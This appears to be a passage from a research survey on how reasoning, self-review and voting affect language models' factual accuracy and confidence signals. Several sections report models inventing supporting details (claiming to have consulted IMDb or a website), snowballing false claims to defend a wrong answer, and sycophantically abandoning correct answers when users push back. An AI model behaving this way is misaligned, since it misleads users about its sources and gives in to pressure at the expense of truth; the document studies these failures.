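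Reasoning may be easier to turn off when a test asks whether a claim is true than when it asks open-ended questions. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) reports that models often keep writing out their reasoning after a user switches it off, and do so more on open-ended questions than on yes-or-no ones.

The same study found that, with reasoning on, models write much less before a yes-or-no answer than before an open one. That could weaken the effect of reasoning on verdicts, because a short trace provides less extra computation and less room for related facts, the two mechanisms that seem to help with recall. Asking the model to state the relevant facts before its verdict might make up for this, but these studies don't test it.

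### How reasoning affects confidence

A checker needs to give a confidence score with each verdict so that users can look up the most doubtful claims first. Chain-of-thought prompting can make a model's verdicts more accurate while making its scores less informative.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, studied hallucination detectors, which estimate whether a model's answer is wrong. They tested every combination of eight detectors, four models, three kinds of chain-of-thought prompt, four sets of questions or texts, and two ways of grading answers. In 440 of the 768 combinations (57%), the detector's ROC-AUC fell when the model reasoned first.

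DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, answered 54.6% of MMLU questions correctly without reasoning and 77.4% with it. But its token probabilities became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and their ROC-AUC fell from 71.8 to 64.2. After reasoning, the model gave nearly all the probability to one option, whether or not that option was right.

In another case, a model gave a wrong answer when asked for Walter Matthau's first film. With a chain-of-thought prompt, it added that the answer relied on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", which it had not consulted. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

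Cheng and colleagues' counts only partly support their conclusion that detectors that ask the model to assess itself worsen most. One such detector did worse in 68 of 96 combinations, but two detectors that don't ask for self-assessment did worse in 68 and 64. The total of 440 implies that a detector that uses the model's stated certainty did worse in only 42 of 96. The counts also don't show how large each drop was.

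Part of the decline in ROC-AUC may have a harmless cause. Suppose a model makes 40 errors without reasoning, and 20 of them are obvious from their low probability. If reasoning corrects those 20, the remaining errors are the ones that are harder to detect. The detector's ROC-AUC then falls, even though the user faces fewer errors and no signal has been lost.

Yoon and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions, and had each model rate its confidence in its answers on a ten-step scale. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy.

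Expected calibration error, one of these measures, groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If 100 answers have a stated confidence of 90% and 70 are right, the error for that group is 20 points. The table compares GLM-4-32B with its reasoning version, GLM-Z1, in percentages and points.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | ROC-AUC |
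|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 | 81.4 | 8.4 | 67.5 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-Z1 | 82.4 | 2.9 | 77.7 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-4 | 64.0 | 24.6 | 64.3 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-Z1 | 57.0 | 20.9 | 72.1 |

On NonambigQA, a set of unambiguous Google queries, the reasoning version answered fewer questions correctly, but its confidence scores better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Those scores were still about 21 points off on average.

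Qwen3-32B is the only model the study tested both with and without reasoning, but this comparison is less dependable. All the published scores for Qwen3-32B with reasoning are identical to those of another model, QwQ, which looks like a copying error.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a chain of thought with a direct answer. Yoon and colleagues had both models in each pair write a chain of thought, so they measured the effect of training a model to reason. They also found that calibration improved steadily over a reasoning model's chain of thought, but stayed flat or got worse in the other models. That agrees with the finding that prompting a model to reason, without training it to, can harm its confidence signals.

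The signals differ too. Yoon and colleagues used confidence that the model states after weighing alternatives, while the drop that Cheng and colleagues found on MMLU concerns the probability of the answer token. Let *x* be a claim, *c* a chain of thought and *y* the verdict. With reasoning on, the overall probability of a verdict is

p(*y* | *x*) = Σ p(*c* | *x*) · p(*y* | *x*, *c*)

where the sum runs over all the chains of thought the model might write. The token probability after one trace is only p(*y* | *x*, *c*). Suppose six in ten traces conclude that the Haçienda claim is true and the other four that it is false. After a trace of the first kind, the model may give "true" a probability of 0.98, and after the second kind 0.02. Either number looks certain, but the average is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.60. The doubt shows up as differences between traces, and a single trace hides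 it.

This may be why detectors that compare several answers held up better in the study by Cheng and colleagues. For a closed-book check, a user could have the model judge the claim ten times with reasoning on and use the share of "false" verdicts as the score. This takes ten times as much computation, and it doesn't help if every trace repeats the same error.

Neither study tests claims from another source. Lacombe and colleagues do, but they test whether models know how confident experts are in a claim, rather than whether it is true. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, then hid the labels and asked models to supply them. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 45.0% of the time with its best reasoning budget, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, was right 44.0% of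 the time. With only 300 statements, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

As the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a larger reasoning budget, it increasingly overestimated the experts' confidence. This is worrying in a model used to check claims, because longer reasoning made it rate statements as better established than the experts did. It differs from the usual kind of overconfidence, since a model can be unsure of its answer and still guess "very high".

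### When few claims are false

The usefulness of a checker's flags also depends on the share of claims that are false. Suppose 10% of 1,000 claims are false, and a checker catches 80% of the false claims but wrongly flags 20% of the true ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flags are right, or 31%. In general, if *r* is the share of claims that are false, *s* the share of false claims caught, and *f* the share of true claims wrongly flagged, then

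share of flags that are right = *r* · *s* / (*r* · *s* + (1 − *r*) · *f*)

If half the claims were false, the same checker's flags would be right 80% of the time. If 10% were false, it would have to flag fewer than 9% of the true claims for most of its flags to be right.

The checker in this example is better than the small models that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested. For a checker that gives only two verdicts, ROC-AUC is the average of the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims passed, so this one scores 80, while the small models' written verdicts averaged 72.0. A checker that catches 72% of false claims and flags 28% of true ones would produce 324 flags in the same example, and 22% of them would be right.

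Their results show the same effect in real data. Llama's written verdicts had nearly the same ROC-AUC on PopQA (72.8) as on WildHallucinations (73.8), but their PR-AUC was 85.4 on PopQA and 32.0 on WildHallucinations. The scores of near-chance methods suggest that about three-quarters of the PopQA claims were false, compared with about a fifth of the WildHallucinations claims.

Deleting every flagged claim would therefore damage a mostly accurate draft. In the example, it would remove 180 true statements along with 80 false ones. It is better to look up the flagged claims. Searching for only those 260 claims can find 80 of the 100 errors with about a quarter of the searches needed to check every claim, though 2.7% of the claims that passed would still be false.

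## When a model reviews its own answer

The simplest way to check an answer is to show it to the model that wrote it and ask it to find any mistakes. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction because the model relies only on its own knowledge, without search results, test outcomes or human comments. The model can see its earlier answer while checking it, unlike in factored checking.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) used separate prompts to have a model answer a question, review its answer and report problems, and then answer the original question again with the review in context. A second round repeats the last two steps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The HotpotQA questions were closed-book.

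| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Review guided by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

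Without the answer key, having a model review its own answers never raised a score above its starting point. HotpotQA is the closest of these tests to factual recall, but it had only 100 questions, so the smaller changes in its scores could be due to chance.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues traced several of these gains to the experimenters' use of the answer key to stop the review once an answer was right, which kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. On a multiple-choice test, this raises accuracy even if the review is no better than guessing. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a model that starts with a wrong answer and guesses among the options it hasn't tried will find the right one within two rounds half the time. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it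 reached when the answer key was used.

Other gains from self-review came from a weak first prompt. In one published test, a model had to write text that included every word on a list, and reviewing its own answer raised its score from 44.0 to 67.0. When the first prompt gave clearer instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8, and review lowered the score to 75.1.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone gets a model to correct itself on general tasks. They identified the feedback step as the bottleneck. Self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after training on large amounts of data, and on a few tasks that suit it unusually well. They put Chain-of-Verification in the last group, because a model can check the names in a list one by one.

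### Errors fixed and right answers spoiled

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right at first, *f* the share of wrong answers that review fixes, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

new accuracy = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that an equation of this kind is exact accounting rather than a theory about models. It holds whenever someone grades the same questions before and after by the same rule.

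Suppose that 80% of a model's first answers are right (*a* = 0.8), and that review fixes 30% of the wrong answers (*f* = 0.3) and spoils 10% of the right ones (*h* = 0.1). Of 1,000 answers, 800 are right at first. Review spoils 80 of these and fixes 60 of the 200 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 0.78, even though review fixes wrong answers at three times the rate at which it spoils right ones. Accuracy would stay the same if *h* were *f*(1 − *a*)/*a*, or 0.075.

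This condition is stricter for more accurate models. At an accuracy of 95%, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a review that spoils more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error. GPT-4 had about this accuracy on GSM8K, and one round of review took it from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Reitich notes that only nine answers were wrong before the review, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right ones, depending on how many errors it fixed, which the totals don't show.

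Repeating the review doesn't solve the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that if the two rates for a question stay constant, the chance of a right answer moves toward *f*/(*f* + *h*), wherever it starts. With the rates above, that limit is 0.75, so a chance of 0.8 falls to 0.78 after one round and 0.768 after two, while a chance of 0.6 rises to 0.66 after one. The rates differ from question to question, so a limit calculated from average rates is only a rough guide.

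*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, counted both kinds of change for five models with reasoning off. Review spoiled 342 right answers and fixed 233 wrong ones. In about 70% of the spoiled cases, the model had reported a problem that wasn't there. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had most often repeated it. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, which fits the formula, since models get more easy questions right and so have more answers to spoil.

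### Newer models on expert questions

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report better results. Their test closest to factual recall is the text-only, multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that require both knowledge and reasoning. They used the same three steps as Huang and colleagues. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

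| Model | Right at first (%) | Right after review (%) | Errors fixed, *f* | Right answers spoiled, *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 9.5 | 12.5 | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.5 | 23.5 | 19% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 16% | 27% |

All five models scored higher after review, though only the gains of DeepSeek and Flash Lite were statistically significant. Four of the models abandoned more than half of their right answers, but their scores still rose because they had so few right answers to lose. If Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same rates on a test where it was right 80% of the time, its accuracy would fall to about 61%, although it would probably abandon fewer answers on easier questions.

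The choice of questions may also explain some of the gain. The exam's makers kept questions that leading models had failed, so a model's top choice is wrong more often than usual, and switching to almost any other option can help.

A reasoning model may already have reviewed its answer in its chain of thought. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first answer in reasoning models' traces with their final answer on mathematics problems, and concluded that the first one matters most. The models reviewed their work more often on easier problems than on harder ones, where a review might have found more errors.

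### False statements in defense of an answer

GPT-4 said yes when asked whether any US senator had represented New Hampshire and attended the University of Pennsylvania, and it named John P. Hale. When asked in a separate session whether Hale had attended that university, it said no, he had attended Bowdoin. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) use the term "snowballing" for this pattern, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then makes further false statements that support it.

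"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 500 yes-or-no questions about senators, 500 about whether a number is prime, and 500 about whether a set of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT got 39.9% right and GPT-4 got 16.6%. Both models began with yes or no more than 95% of the time, before writing any reasoning that could have helped them find the answer. The researchers then took the false claim from each explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

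After answering "Yes", the model samples its explanation from p(explanation | question, "Yes"). To be consistent with that answer, the explanation needs a senator who attended the university, whether or not there was one. In a new session, the "Yes" is no longer in the context, so what the model learned about Hale has more influence on the answer. A false statement therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. GPT-4 had stored Hale's college but produced it only when the context didn't make a different one more likely.

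Only the questions about senators test stored facts, because the prompt listed the flights and testing for primes is a calculation. The 67% and 87% may also overstate how well the models judge claims, since every claim they judged was false and a model that leaned toward "no" would have scored well.

When prompted with "Let's think step by step", the models reasoned before answering and made no mistakes about senators, and their error rates fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained snowballed claims, because an early mistake in the reasoning can have the same effect as a premature "Yes".

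A review that repeats the wrong answer could make things worse. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains snowballing by association, with each appearance of the wrong answer in the context strengthening its link to further false statements.

### The pull of the earlier answer

Researchers can measure how strongly seeing its first answer affects a model's second attempt by hiding that answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. A second prompt then let the model change its answer. This prompt showed the first answer in half of the tests and replaced it with "xx" in the other half. It also included advice from an invented second model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank.

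Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was shown. When its answer was shown with blank advice, Gemma never changed it, and its confidence was 21 points too high although it had received no new information. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also kept visible answers more often than hidden ones.

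The researchers asked Gemma to pick the even number from a pair and showed it a wrong answer as its own. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying. A model is therefore less likely to keep a wrong answer when it can easily see the error, which it usually can't do with a half-remembered fact.

Disagreement pulled in the other direction, and too strongly. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

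(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

and it should keep its answer. When its own answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as the rule allows. A drop of that size would take it from 0.80 to about 0.37, and it would switch. A reviewing model can thus cling to a wrong answer when the prompt is neutral and give up a right one when the prompt suggests a mistake.

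### "Are you sure?"

Asking a model whether it is sure can imply that its answer was wrong, even if the question offers no argument. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Laban and colleagues found in 2023 that asking only "are you sure?" led models to change 46% of their answers, averaged over ten models and seven classification tasks.

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) tested four later models on 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. After each first answer, they replied either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", in separate conversations. Each cell gives the number of wrong answers corrected, right answers changed to wrong ones, and right answers at the end.

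| Model | Right at first | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 / 174 | 11 / 14 / 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 / 67 | 11 / 30 / 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 / 132 | 11 / 93 / 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 / 79 | 18 / 14 / 77 |

The same review prompt can help one model and harm another. GPT-5.2 gave up 54% of its right answers after a mild question and 23% after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its right answers after the question but lost 71% of them after the contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro improved slightly after the question, because it fixed 23% of its errors and got only about 1% of its right answers wrong on review.

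When challenged, models may switch to wrong answers more often on factual questions. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave models plausible arguments for wrong answers and found that the models gave in more readily on subjects such as security studies and professional law than on mathematics.

A model will sometimes change its answer without being challenged, just because it answers twice. To control for this, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, repeated each conversation with the user's challenge deleted. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, most with reasoning off. On moral questions, they measured changes of verdict rather than errors. A user's opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger on these questions when the model's own answers were divided than when they all agreed.

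The researchers also used arithmetic questions, where it is clear whether a changed answer is a correction. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often wrote out the calculation again, and 85–94% of those replies ended with the correct answer, depending on the wording of the challenge. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

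### Voting instead of reviewing

Instead of reviewing its answer, a model could use the same computation to generate more first answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced a method that samples several chains of thought for the same question and takes the most common final answer. The model generates each chain separately, so an early mistake in one can't affect the others.

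Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 on GSM8K to compare voting with debate, in which copies of a model read and criticize each other's answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Voting was more accurate than debate with six responses (85.3% against 83.2%) and with nine (88.2% against 83.0%). Voting with three responses reached 82.5%. One round of self-review also takes three calls, but it lowered the accuracy of a slightly newer version of the same model from 75.9% to 75.1%.

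Voting works less well for recall, because it can only strengthen an answer that the model already tends to give. Suppose each chain names the right venue, the Boardwalk, with probability 0.6 and otherwise names the Haçienda. A vote among nine chains is then right 73% of the time. If the probability is 0.4, the vote is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than a single chain. A right answer with probability 0.4 can still win if the wrong answers are scattered over many clubs, but models often repeat the same false association. This may be why a vote among 32 direct answers added little in Yang and colleagues' experiments on closed-book questions.

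Voting also works only when a user can count matching answers. Ten biographies of the same person rarely agree word for word, so a user would first have to split a draft into verification questions and then vote on the answer to each.

### Reviews that are worth running

Review works best when a wrong answer is easy to recognize. Stav and colleagues also tested logic puzzles in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. A solution is hard to find, but the model can check one just by going through the formula. Review raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones. A claim about where a band played can't be checked this way. The model has to recall the fact, which it may already have failed to do when it first answered.

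In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors on mathematics problems were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. After three rounds of review, GPT-3.5 had fixed 68% of its errors, while DeepSeek had fixed only 20%. The paper suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which rereading doesn't expose. A wrongly remembered fact is probably closer to a deep error than to a slip. *AhaPro* (2026) cites evidence that models correct reasoning errors better when told where the mistake is. For a factual draft, this would mean asking about one claim rather than whether the whole text is right.

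The prompt should also give the model something to do other than agree or apologize. Factored checking does this by hiding the first answer. If the answer must stay visible, asking for the relevant facts before the verdict is safer than asking "Are you sure?". Claude Sonnet 4.6's written calculations suggest that this could work, but they come from arithmetic, where a model can rederive the answer instead of recalling it.

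The effect of review also depends on which answers are reviewed. In the example with 800 right answers out of 1,000, reviewing everything left 780 right. Suppose the user has the model review only the 200 answers it is least sure of, and 100 of those are right. At the same rates, the model fixes 30 errors and makes 10 right answers wrong, so the total rises to 820. Review would lower the total only if *h* in that group exceeded 0.3. It would probably be higher there than average, since models change their answers most readily when they are unsure. The method also requires a usable measure of confidence, such as disagreement among several sampled answers.

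## Facts that reasoning does not recover

Even with reasoning on, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could not reliably answer questions about roughly one in seven of the facts in WikiProfile. They had stored most of these facts but failed to recall them, and they had never stored the rest. A model can also repeat the same wrong answer every time, and longer reasoning may only lead it to answer questions it should have declined. A user sees a fluent wrong answer in all of these cases and needs a test to tell them apart.

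### Facts the model never stored

With reasoning on, a model can sometimes correctly answer a question about a fact it has not stored, by inferring the fact from others or guessing well. Calderon and colleagues call this profile "inference without encoding" and warn that relying on it may promote false answers.

The same steps can lead to a wrong answer, and the trace reads like a justification either way. Knowing that Oasis came from Manchester could lead a model to the Boardwalk, but also to any other small club in the city.

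Even with reasoning, GPT-5-mini failed on about four out of five facts it had not stored. Some of the facts it got right may have been stored but missed by the passage tasks.

Models rarely declined to answer on WikiProfile, where refusals, unverifiable answers and partially correct answers together made up less than 5% of replies. Yet more than half of the facts were not encoded in two of the Gemma3 models, so most of those models' replies about these facts must have been guesses. The models were prompted to give only a short answer, which probably encouraged guessing.

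Guesses tend to vary, so a model that names a different club each time probably either hasn't stored the right one or can't recall it. WikiProfile's passage tasks can distinguish these two cases, but anyone who has the passage already has the answer, so the test is more useful for a whole subject than for a single fact. For example, before having a model check drafts about town councils, a user could take 50 facts from council minutes and count how many the model completes. If it completes few, closed-book checking won't work for that subject.

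### Stored facts that stay out of reach

With reasoning on, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts in WikiProfile although they had encoded them. This is a best case. The share peaked at 33% in the Gemma3 family, and recovery rates imply about 18% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 19% for GPT-5-mini and 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Most users would see fewer failures than this, because WikiProfile uses a strict rule for counting a fact as known. With reasoning, GPT-5 missed about 5% of the facts it had encoded on direct questions alone and about 7% on reverse questions. Obscure facts remain the main problem. Even with reasoning, Gemini-3-Pro was about four times as likely to miss a rare encoded fact as a popular one.

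Writing out related facts can help a model recall an answer only if it has stored some, and it may have stored very few about an obscure band. Calderon and colleagues mention one remedy, which is to add question-and-answer pairs to the training text so that each fact appears in more than one form.

The usual sign of this failure is that the model gets a fact right in one form of question and wrong in another. It may fail to name the Boardwalk but pick it from a list of four clubs. A single correct choice is weak evidence, since a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Repeating the question with the options in a different order, as the WikiProfile tests did, gives better evidence. If the model still picks the Boardwalk, it has probably stored the fact, and a recitation prompt or a question from the other direction might get it to produce the name.

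### Errors that every sample repeats

Asking a question several times won't expose errors that a model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these errors "self-consistent". For each question, they compared a model's most probable answer with 15 randomly sampled answers, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent only if all 16 had the same meaning.

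One study tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer across samples. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models grow.

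They are also harder to detect. The table gives ROC-AUC scores for several detectors, averaged over four models and two question sets. Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. The researchers trained each probe on one question set and tested it on the other.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 75 | 56 |
| Model's own true-or-false judgment | 79 | 66 |
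| Semantic entropy | 88 | 46 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 89 | 75 |
| The same probe plus a probe of a second model | 92 | 83 |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance at detecting self-consistent errors, partly because these errors, by definition, show no variation. Some right answers do vary, so the method rates the errors as safer than the right answers.

The last row shows that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. A user can therefore check an answer by asking a model from another family. If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and the claim needs to be checked against a document. Even if they agree, they could share a popular misconception. Tan and colleagues suspect that misconceptions in training text and biases from later training cause some of these errors, but they did not test this.

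Reasoning may make the remaining errors more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. Each model answered every question eight times. The study measures how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide. If *n* of the answers are wrong, and *n*ₐ of those give the particular wrong answer *a*, then

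C = Σ *n*ₐ(*n*ₐ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1))

where the sum runs over all the different wrong answers. Suppose that a model gives four wrong answers about Oasis, three naming the Haçienda and one naming the Apollo. Then C = (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3) = 0.5.

C was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two models on five question sets), with a median increase of 0.13. This could be partly because models that reason get only the hardest questions wrong. But when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, C was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough data.

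This did not make voting worse overall. Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right, from an average of 37% to 14%. Users therefore see fewer errors, but the remaining errors are more likely to win a vote. Giving confident answers more weight was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and question set. The questions were about mathematics and science, so the effect on factual recall may differ.

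A model's answers can also agree across runs because of the order of the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared tests that different people had run on the same models. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every person's run for 28% of the cases. Some of this agreement came from the position of the options. According to Althoubi, shuffling them in that study lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Agreement on a multiple-choice answer is therefore not evidence that it is correct unless the options have been shuffled.

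These errors may have no visible sign. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on Apple devices and found that the model's stated confidence averaged about 99%. A classifier given only the features visible to a user separated confident errors from right answers no better than chance. On trivia questions, comparing five sampled answers detected errors better than stated confidence did, but it can't catch an error that all five share.

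### When longer reasoning produces more answers

Zhao and colleagues designed their test of longer reasoning to distinguish wrong answers from refusals. They told most of their 14 models to answer only if they were sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". To lengthen the reasoning, they raised a model's effort setting or its token limit. With some open models, they instead added the word "Wait" whenever the model would have stopped reasoning.

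With longer reasoning, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 points for GPT-OSS-20B, 15 for GPT-5 mini, 12 for o3-mini and 9 for GPT-5. They fell by about 4 points for Grok-3 mini and 12 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but in 93% and 89% of the cases where an error disappeared, respectively, the model had declined to answer. Longer reasoning thus changed how readily models answered, in either direction, far more than it changed what they could recall.

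One trace from GPT-OSS-20B shows how reasoning can turn a guess into an answer. At low effort, the model considered a few possibilities and declined to answer. At high effort, it first suggested that a researcher had received an honor "maybe in 2005", mentioned a website it could not consult, and then wrote that it was fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues see this as confirmation bias, in which the model makes up details that support its first guess.

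They also report that wrong answers appear earlier in longer traces. In GPT-OSS-20B's traces, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces had more than eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens than it did at low effort. The share of the trace that followed the wrong answer rose from about half to over 80%. That still fits their explanation, because most of the extra text came after the model had named its answer.

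Turning reasoning on has a different effect from lengthening it. The next table shows how the same models' SimpleQA results changed when they went from no reasoning, or almost none, to a small amount. The share of refusals is what remains after subtracting the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Model | Right (%), off → on | Wrong (%), off → on | Declined (%), off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 55.4 → 43.7 |
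| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 2.6 → 37.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 58.3 → 29.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 39.5 → 27.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 19.1 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 47.4 → 63.5 |

GPT-5's gain looks like real recall, because it attempted more questions and the share of its attempts that were right rose from 45% to 74%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave more right answers, but that share hardly changed (30% and 32%). Much of its gain may therefore come from attempting more questions, although the ones it newly attempted were probably harder. The Qwen models recalled nothing extra but declined to answer more often, which makes them safer to use.

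A few hundred tokens of reasoning can therefore help a model recall facts it fails to give directly, but several thousand more usually add little. Gekhman and colleagues found much the same with long dummy traces.

To test for this condition, one can run the same questions at two reasoning settings and count right, wrong and declined answers separately. One can also check whether the low setting cuts the reasoning short. With a limit of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped partway through a plan to look for an answer, then declined to answer. With 512, it finished, wrote that it seemed to be getting confirmation, and gave a wrong answer.

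### Why more computation runs out

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the limit. Let *A* be the right answer to a question *c*, let *M* be the trained model and let *R* be its final reply. In a closed-book test, the reply can depend on the right answer only through what the model learned in training. A standard result called the data-processing inequality then gives

I(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *M* | *c*)

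where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. No matter how long the model reasons or how many samples a user draws, the reply can't contain more information about the answer than the weights do. If there are *m* equally likely answers, it follows that

probability of error ≥ 1 − (I(*A*; *M* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*

If a question asks for a birthday, with 365 possible days, and the model's weights contain no information about it, the probability of error is at least 1 − log 2 / log 365, or 88%. The bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, but it shows that reasoning can't recover a missing fact.

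The theorem places no such limit on stored facts, because the weights contain plenty of information about the answer. Zhao and colleagues call questions about stored facts compute-limited and the others information-limited. They compared the two by giving GPT-5 mini difficult research questions with and without a search tool. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and reduced wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

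For the strongest models, though, some of the plateau is probably a failure of recall rather than missing information. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports that one of their three tests, FACTS Parametric, includes only questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia. On WikiProfile, which also draws on Wikipedia, the strongest models had stored most of the facts that they still missed with reasoning on. FACTS Parametric keeps questions that models find hard, so its facts may be less well stored than WikiProfile's.

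### The price of declining

A model that declined to answer whenever it would otherwise be wrong would avoid all of these errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that models can do this well, even when their confidence is well calibrated. A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. Identifying the wrong answers requires discrimination, the ability to separate the two, which ROC-AUC measures. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, confidence signals on realistic factual questions mostly had ROC-AUC scores between 70 and 85.

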